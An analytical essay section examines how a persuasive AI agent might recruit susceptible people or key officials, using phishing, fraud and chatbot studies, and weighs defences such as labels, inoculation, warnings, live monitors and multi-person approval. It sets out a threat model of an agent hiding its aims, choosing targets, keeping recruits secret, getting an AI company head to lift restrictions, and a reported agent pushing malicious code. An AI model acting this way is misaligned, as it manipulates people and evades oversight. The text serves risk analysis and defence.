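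OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure overstates the loss of interest, because most users didn't pay for ChatGPT and so couldn't choose the model. But it suggests that a company can often outlast this kind of loyalty by offering a replacement and waiting.

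## Whether a susceptible minority or a few key people would be enough

The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o were few enough for OpenAI to disappoint, but 0.1% of a large population might be enough help for a persuader. Most experiments described so far report an average effect, but an agent that can choose its targets can ignore everyone who resists. It needs only enough people who will do what it asks, or a few people whose jobs let them do something important.

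### A small rate in a large population

If an agent reaches N people and a share p of them do what it asks, it can expect N × p helpers. The formula doesn't show who they are. Suppose only 200 people in the world can give the agent a particular kind of access, and they are as likely to agree as anyone else. The chance that at least one of them agrees is 1 − (1 − p)^200.

| Share who yield | Helpers among 100 million people | Chance that at least one of the 200 yields |
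|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

If one person in 10,000 is susceptible, an agent could have 10,000 helpers and still probably lack the particular person it wants. The argument from a susceptible minority is therefore strongest when almost anyone could help, as with sending money or opening a bank account, and much weaker when only a few people can.

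### Trying the same person again

A persuader can also keep trying. If each attempt on a person succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. But attempts on the same person are rarely independent, since someone who refuses once may be someone who would always refuse. They may also report the attempt. The table shows how much these possibilities matter when the first attempt has a 5% chance of success.

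| Assumption | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a fresh 5% chance | 5% | 64% | 92% |
| Half of people never yield, and the rest have a 10% chance each time | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| One person in 20 always yields, and the rest never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Every attempt has a fresh 5% chance, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 5% | 33% | 34% |

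In the third case, trying the same person again doesn't help. An agent that can try 20 different people still has a 64% chance that at least one yields, but an agent that needs one particular person can't switch to others.

Phishing tests give some idea of which assumption is realistic. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or file, or into giving away a password. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reports that a large company sent eight different fake phishing e-mails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.67% of them. If clicks had been independent, about 37% of employees would have clicked at least once and 7% at least twice. The real figures were 32% and 10%, so the clicks were somewhat concentrated in the same people. This is partly because the company put warnings on the e-mails it sent to two thirds of the employees,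 who clicked much less often than the rest.

These results are much closer to the first row of the table than to the third. Nearly a third of the staff eventually clicked, so the danger extended beyond a small gullible group. But many people seem able to resist this kind of attack for a long time. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), 64.5% of more than 1,300 employees fell for none of the test e-mails, up to ten each, that they got in a year. The message also makes a big difference. In tests on almost 20,000 employees of an American hospital system, the least successful e-mail fooled about 2% of those who got it and the most successful fooled 31%.

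Employees at the large company could report suspicious e-mails by pressing a button. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. *Phishing in Organizations* estimates that if an attacker e-mailed 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. But at the rates in the study, about four of the 100 would enter a password or take some other dangerous step, perhaps before the company learned of the attack.

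### What fraud shows about choosing targets

Fraudsters have always depended on a few people saying yes. Many send e-mails asking for help moving a Nigerian fortune abroad. Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that using such a notorious story makes sense because scammers lose money on false positives, the people they spend time on who never pay. An absurd story puts off all but the most gullible, as Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) explains, so the scammer wastes less time on the people who reply.

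Suppose each victim pays a scammer $2,000, and following up a reply costs the scammer $20 if a person does it or 50 cents if an AI does.

| E-mail | Replies | Victims among them | Profit with human labour | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 5 | −$10,000 | $9,500 |
| Absurd | 50 | 3 | $5,000 | $5,975 |

Only the absurd e-mail is profitable with human labour, but with AI the believable one earns more and also catches two people who would have ignored the absurd one. Herley finds that as potential victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue falls sharply. Cheap AI conversation could therefore make it worthwhile to look for kinds of susceptibility too rare for human scammers to pursue.

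Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which e-mails succeed. The Nigerian story might just be what inexperienced scammers copy, while better ones make more money with something else.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that scammers select their targets. It reports interviews with 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Traffickers had forced most of them to work there. In these scams, the scammer builds a friendship or romance by text over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Workers had to find out each target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, replied slowly or kept expressing doubts.

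Fraudsters who find susceptible people can take large sums from them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to romance and confidence fraud. Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026) gives the number of investment fraud complaints as 72,984. That is roughly one for every 4,700 Americans, with an average loss of about $118,000. Many victims never complain, so the true rate is probably higher.

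These losses are evidence against the view that people reliably see through claims that could ruin them. Mercier could reply that the overwhelming majority of Americans lost nothing. But most of them probably never had a long conversation with a capable scammer, so we can't tell how many would have resisted one.

AI already plays some part in this. The FBI's report included a section on AI-related scams for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That is about 4% of all reported losses. The true share could be very different, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

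Experiments suggest that AI is at least as good as people at the early stages of a scam. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups. An AI researched the people in one group online and wrote each of them a personal e-mail, and 54% clicked on the link. An e-mail written by human experts also got 54% of its recipients to click, while an ordinary phishing e-mail got 12%. The participants had signed up for targeted marketing e-mails, so they had reason to expect such messages, and clicking on a link is much easier than handing over money. The experts sent everyone in their group the same e-mail, so the AI's research on each person gave it no visible advantage. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) reports a study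 of 9,000 people at a university that also found AI-written phishing as effective as e-mails by communications professionals.

Gressel and colleagues tested something closer to a romance scam. For a week, 22 volunteers each texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%, a difference of about six people. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. But the human partners had only six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the AI's.

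In the real operations, senior staff take over when it's time to get the victim's money, because this step requires improvisation and a mistake can waste weeks of work. Insiders said everyone used ChatGPT, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages, but that trafficked workers were still cheaper than full automation. So AI seems able to win the trust a scam depends on, but nobody has shown that it can get someone's savings without human help.

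### Delusions linked to chatbots

Some people have formed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and a few have acted on them. Such people might seem easy to recruit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that would be 70,000 and 150,000 people, with some overlap.

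Both numbers are uncertain because the signs are rare. Suppose five users in every 10,000 are really in trouble, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 15 people, ten of them by mistake. OpenAI warns about such false positives and says its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. OpenAI points out that they occur in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who are unwell. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, several times the share of users OpenAI flagged in a week. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since most people with schizophrenia wouldn't show signs of it to a chatbot in any given week, but the comparison shows that OpenAI's figure alone isn't evidence of more psychosis than expected.

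Individual cases are also hard to interpret. In 2025, psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged her, but she had also been short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. Experts have warned that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thought, particularly in people with a history of mental illness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Chatbots quite plausibly make some delusions worse and occasionally help to start one. To find out how often, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access to a chatbot, or with chatbots that respond differently to strange ideas.

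Causing a delusion is also different from controlling the person who has it. A sycophantic chatbot may be following the user as much as leading them. A better test of control would be whether such users did something they hadn't wanted to do when the chatbot asked them to. OpenAI's estimates don't measure that, and running the experiment on people who are ill would be unethical.

### What susceptible recruits could deliver

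A recruit who will do anything for an agent is useful only if he can do something the agent needs. In the phishing study, the employees who fell for phishing most often were 18- and 19-year-olds and those who mainly used one specialised program, such as shop staff. They probably had less access to important systems than senior engineers. A person in the middle of a psychotic episode is likely to have trouble keeping a responsible job, let alone following a complicated plan. Emotional attachment is less disabling than psychosis, so people attached to an agent might be more capable helpers.

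Scammers look for people who are both susceptible and rich, and an agent would have to look for people who are both susceptible and in a useful job. If one person in 1,000 is devoted enough and one in 1,000 has a useful job, one in a million meets both conditions, assuming the two are unrelated. In a population of 100 million, that is 100 people. An agent that talks to everyone could find them, but one that has to approach strangers would find it much harder.

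People who would never have met could work together through an agent that all of them trust. A programmer, a lawyer and someone with money might achieve much more together than separately, and none of them would need to know the whole plan. But secrecy gets harder with every recruit. If each has a 2% chance per month of telling someone who would intervene, a group of 50 has a 36% chance of staying secret for one month and a 5% chance of staying secret for three. An agent with many recruits therefore needs to finish quickly or give them tasks that look harmless.

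The people an agent wins over may not stay loyal, either. Barker found that most people who joined the Moonies left within two years, even though they lived among other members. Some fraud victims also stop paying when an outsider warns them. Since 2024 the FBI has contacted more than 8,000 people in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam, and it says this has prevented more than $500 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The people who are easiest for an agent to win over may also be the easiest for someone else to win back, though that would matter less if the agent needed only a single favour.

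### People in key positions

An agent could instead pick its targets for their jobs and accept that they will be harder to persuade. Criminals already do this in business e-mail compromise, where they typically pose as a manager or supplier to get an employee to send a payment. It cost victims about $3 billion in 2025, more than three times as much as romance and confidence fraud. The employee usually thinks the payment is part of the job, so one believable request is enough.

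Some people who worry about persuasive AI imagine a more powerful target, such as the head of an AI company. That person could give a model more computing power or remove some of its restrictions, and its code might end up in software all over the world. They would be easy to reach, since they probably use the model every day, and they have strong reasons to want to believe it is safe. An agent might not have to change such a person's mind, only encourage a decision they already found tempting. The data analysts who usually followed an AI agent's lead were also deciding between options they could defend. Similarly, if an agent adopted an ambitious politician as its proxy, its advice would mostly be about how to get what the politician already wanted.

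But powerful people are used to others trying to persuade them, and they have advisers, lawyers and rivals who look for mistakes. Anyone the AI persuaded to make a strange decision would have to defend it to people who hadn't spent months talking to the AI. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which an AI agent pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code. A student had warned the maintainer about the code, and the maintainer refused to accept it.

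Advisers offer much less protection if they all rely on the same AI. A chief executive who asks five colleagues for their opinions may get five versions of the AI's answer. Leaders can also ignore their advisers or replace them with more agreeable ones. There is little direct evidence on how often leaders give in to a skilled persuader, and the figures on business e-mail compromise don't help much because they leave out failed attempts.

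### Requiring several people to agree

*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that cybersecurity specialists warn against approval processes that rely on one person's judgment. If an agent has a 5% chance of persuading each of two officials, and they decide independently, it has a one in 400 chance of persuading both. With three officials, the chance of persuading all of them is one in 8,000.

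Real decisions are less independent than this. The second official may sign because the first one did. If the second signs half the time when the first has signed, the agent's chance is 2.5%, ten times the result of the simple calculation. The agent's chance is also higher if more people are allowed to sign. If any two of 20 managers can approve a request, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing, there is a 26% chance that at least two will agree. But the agent would then have to approach managers who refuse, and any of them might report it. If two managers agree and each of the other 18 has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody does is only 15%.

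A rule that names the approvers in advance, makes them check the request separately and requires them to report suspicious approaches would therefore be a strong defence, even against an agent much more persuasive than any human. But it protects only the decisions it covers, and a request that looks routine may need just one signature. An agent might also find it easier to persuade a busy manager to stop requiring a second signature from everyone than to win over both officials each time.

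## How people and institutions adapt to persuasive AI

People will adapt to persuasive AI, just as they adapted to fraud with rules such as requiring two managers to approve a payment. Most participants in the experiments so far had little practice at resisting AI persuasion. If AI's advantage depends on catching people off guard, it should shrink as they learn to expect persuasion, but much of the advantage may remain if it comes from having more evidence available than anyone else.

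### Learning to recognise persuasion

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people gradually learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. Once people recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently. A customer may be pleased to hear that a jacket suits him until he remembers that the shop assistant earns commission. He might still buy the jacket, but he'll want a better reason. The model implies that a new kind of persuader is most effective early on, before people have learned its methods.

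Inoculation tries to speed up this learning. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People hear a weak version of a misleading argument along with a rebuttal, which should prepare them for a stronger version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that this also protects people against arguments the rebuttal didn't cover. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) puts the meta-analysis's average effects for inoculation and advance warnings at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations (SDs). If changes in opinion had an SD of 22 points, as in an earlier experiment the paper cites, that would be 8 or 9 points, almost as much as a typical conversation with an AI moves people. But most of this evidence comes from fixed messages, not from a persuader that can answer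 back.

Newer versions of inoculation teach people to recognise misleading techniques, such as scapegoating, instead of particular arguments. In a large field test on YouTube, 90-second videos made people better at identifying manipulative content, at a cost of about 5 cents per view. But people can identify manipulation without resisting it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people spot it, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

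The protection can fade within weeks. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who had played a game about misinformation techniques were still more sceptical of fake news three months later if the researchers kept testing them. Without regular tests, the effect was no longer detectable after two months.

Teaching people about AI may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people became less susceptible to AI persuasion after spending about 15 minutes playing the role of a language model in training. Neither their self-reported knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the improvement.

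### Labels and motives

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. This probably does little to protect them from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies. The researchers told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.7 to 2.0).

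Some earlier studies found a penalty for AI authorship. But the ones described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* mostly measured how people rated the message or its source, not whether their opinions changed.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on which AI had been persuasive before. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue and that it would hide its aim. Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

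The label was redundant, since 98–99% of people in every group realised they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% remembered seeing one. Familiarity with chatbots evidently hadn't made people resistant. Those who saw the instructions argued back more but didn't leave the conversation any sooner than the others.

Knowing an AI's motive may help because people tend to assume it doesn't have one. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments in which people read an argument against their own view. They were more open to it if the researchers said an AI had written it, because they thought an AI would be well informed, less biased and not trying to persuade them. The experiments measured openness and willingness to share the argument rather than persuasion, so they don't contradict the finding that labels leave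 persuasion unchanged. But they suggest a label could sometimes make people less wary, whereas knowing the chatbot's instructions corrects their mistake about its motive.

The disclosure revealed several things at once, so we can't be sure that people were reacting to the motive. Learning that a chatbot plans to hide something might put people off, whatever its aim.

### Warnings

A warning can reduce AI persuasion without revealing anything about a particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers or users can "prompt" AI models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the AI would argue made no clear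 difference. The pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with almost 7 in the British experiment. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

Vague warnings about bias may not make AI less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. A notice that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts had no clear effect. Persuasion fell by 28% when the researchers told people that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and showed them its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. People may see bias as an honest mistake unless it seems to benefit someone they distrust.

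### Persuaders that hide their aims

Showing people a chatbot's instructions protects them only if the instructions are genuine. A law can require a campaign to publish its chatbot's instructions, but an agent with its own aims could stay silent about them or claim a harmless motive.

Hiding its aim makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told some chatbots to promote sponsored books without customers noticing. Only 15% of these customers reported any bias, but fewer of them chose a sponsored book (41%, compared with 61% when the chatbot had no instruction to be subtle). Since 20% would have chosen one by chance, concealment roughly halved the chatbot's influence.

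The same research shows that disclosure can fail. When the researchers warned customers about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the disclosure, and the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps customers expect shops to promote things, or didn't mind because the book was free.

Software could instead point out manipulation as it happens. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards harmful choices, such as risky investments. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points in the chatbot's direction, but only 3.3 points when a tool highlighted the chatbot's tactics and named its hidden aims. The tool could do this because it could see the chatbot's plan. When the researchers asked an AI to find the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human judges, and the humans agreed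 only moderately with each other.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a monitor without that access, a separate AI that watched the conversation and warned people when it detected manipulation. Immediate warnings cut the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. Explaining the tactics in advance had no clear benefit. Four fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the warnings seem to have changed what people did without making them better at noticing manipulation. The experiment had only 150 participants, split into five groups.

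The table compares these defences. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the experiments measured different things.

| Defence | Reduction in influence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Label saying the source is an AI | None detected | An honest persuader |
| "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 14%, possibly chance | An honest seller |
| Showing the aim and instructions | 50% | An honest persuader |
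| Tool that names tactics and aims | 78% | Access to the persuader's plan |
| Warning that AI can be told to persuade | 48% | People remembering it |
| Saying the AI favours the other party | 28% | Distrust of that party |
| Live warnings from a separate AI | 25% | A monitor that can detect manipulation |

Only the last three could work against a persuader that lies about its aims, and they removed between a quarter and a half of its influence. If a warning always halved the effect, a persuader twice as effective would cancel out the warning. Warnings may also weaken with repetition. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people get used to security warnings, though changing how the warnings look slows this. Nobody has tested whether a warning about AI still works after months of friendly conversation with the same assistant.

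### How voters judge AI campaigns

People might also punish those who use persuasive AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. They randomly described the conversation as being with a human or a chatbot, and as meant to inform or persuade.

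On a seven-point scale, people in both countries rated contact by AI almost 0.6 points less acceptable than contact by a human. They rated attempts to persuade them less acceptable than attempts to inform them by a similar margin. AI contact and persuasion each also made people think worse of the organisation and more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Combining the two didn't make either one's negative effects worse, and in Britain some of the combined effects were smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

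But people said they were just as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human. If they behave as they say, using AI may damage a campaign's reputation without immediately reducing its audience. The risk to reputation gives a party or charity reason to be careful, but it wouldn't deter an agent that acts under false names and has no reputation to lose.

### Rival persuaders and AI advisers

An honest AI could argue against a dishonest one, and in theory competition between persuaders can bring out more of the truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. They were 10% more accurate overall with two AI advisers arguing opposite sides than with a single adviser. The gain was 15% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 5% for sceptics, who were more likely to start out wrong.

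A skilful debater may also win for bad reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment to test whether jargon, long answers, unnoticed fallacies and anchoring (fixing on an early figure or claim) sway human judges. A more capable persuader would presumably exploit these weaknesses better.

People could instead have an AI adviser that checks claims in every conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which continuous monitoring helped people distinguish true from false claims without measurably more mental effort. The same research found that a monitor that makes mistakes can steer people away from accurate information. An adviser that people always listen to would itself be a powerful persuader, and if it ran on the same model as the AI it was checking, it might share that AI's faults.

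A cheap, less capable AI adviser might even be easier to fool than its user. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the finding stated in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. If this finding holds more widely, people facing a very capable persuader would need an adviser of similar ability that the persuader didn't control.

### Developers' rules

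AI companies can test how persuasive their models are and restrict what the models do. OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of the severe risks in its safety framework, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks it is still learning to measure. A RAND Europe researcher told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

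The change matters because crossing a threshold in the framework can slow a model's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that early signs that one model was nearing the "Critical" level for cybersecurity added urgency to the company's work on safeguards. The 2025 framework has no such threshold for persuasion.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meant to identify models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. The level remains in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, though the company had described the level as exploratory a month earlier. The framework lists manipulation under misuse and covers misalignment separately, so this level is mainly about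 people who use a model to manipulate others, not a model that manipulates people for its own ends. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

### The cost of distrust

Warnings can also stop people from accepting the truth. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT to be truthful, and it defended the consensus among economists. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with only 22% of those given the strongest warning about political bias.

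Suppose an AI makes 90 true claims and 10 false ones, and people accept 40% of each. They end up with 36 true beliefs and 4 false ones. A warning that makes them half as likely to accept any claim leaves them with 18 true beliefs and 2 false ones. Losing 18 true beliefs to avoid 2 false ones does more harm than good if all the beliefs matter equally, but it is worthwhile if a false belief would have cost someone their savings.

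Better training might avoid some of this harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI after their warning. But they tested political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results don't show whether the warning would help people reject bad arguments while still accepting good ones.

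A dishonest persuader could also exploit distrust. Politicians already accuse AI models of bias, and an agent could tell its followers that every other AI is biased against them, much as cult leaders turn members against outsiders. People who believed this would ignore the advisers most likely to expose the agent's lies.

People lose less by checking particular requests than by distrusting a source in general. An employee who calls a manager before sending money can still believe the true things an AI says.
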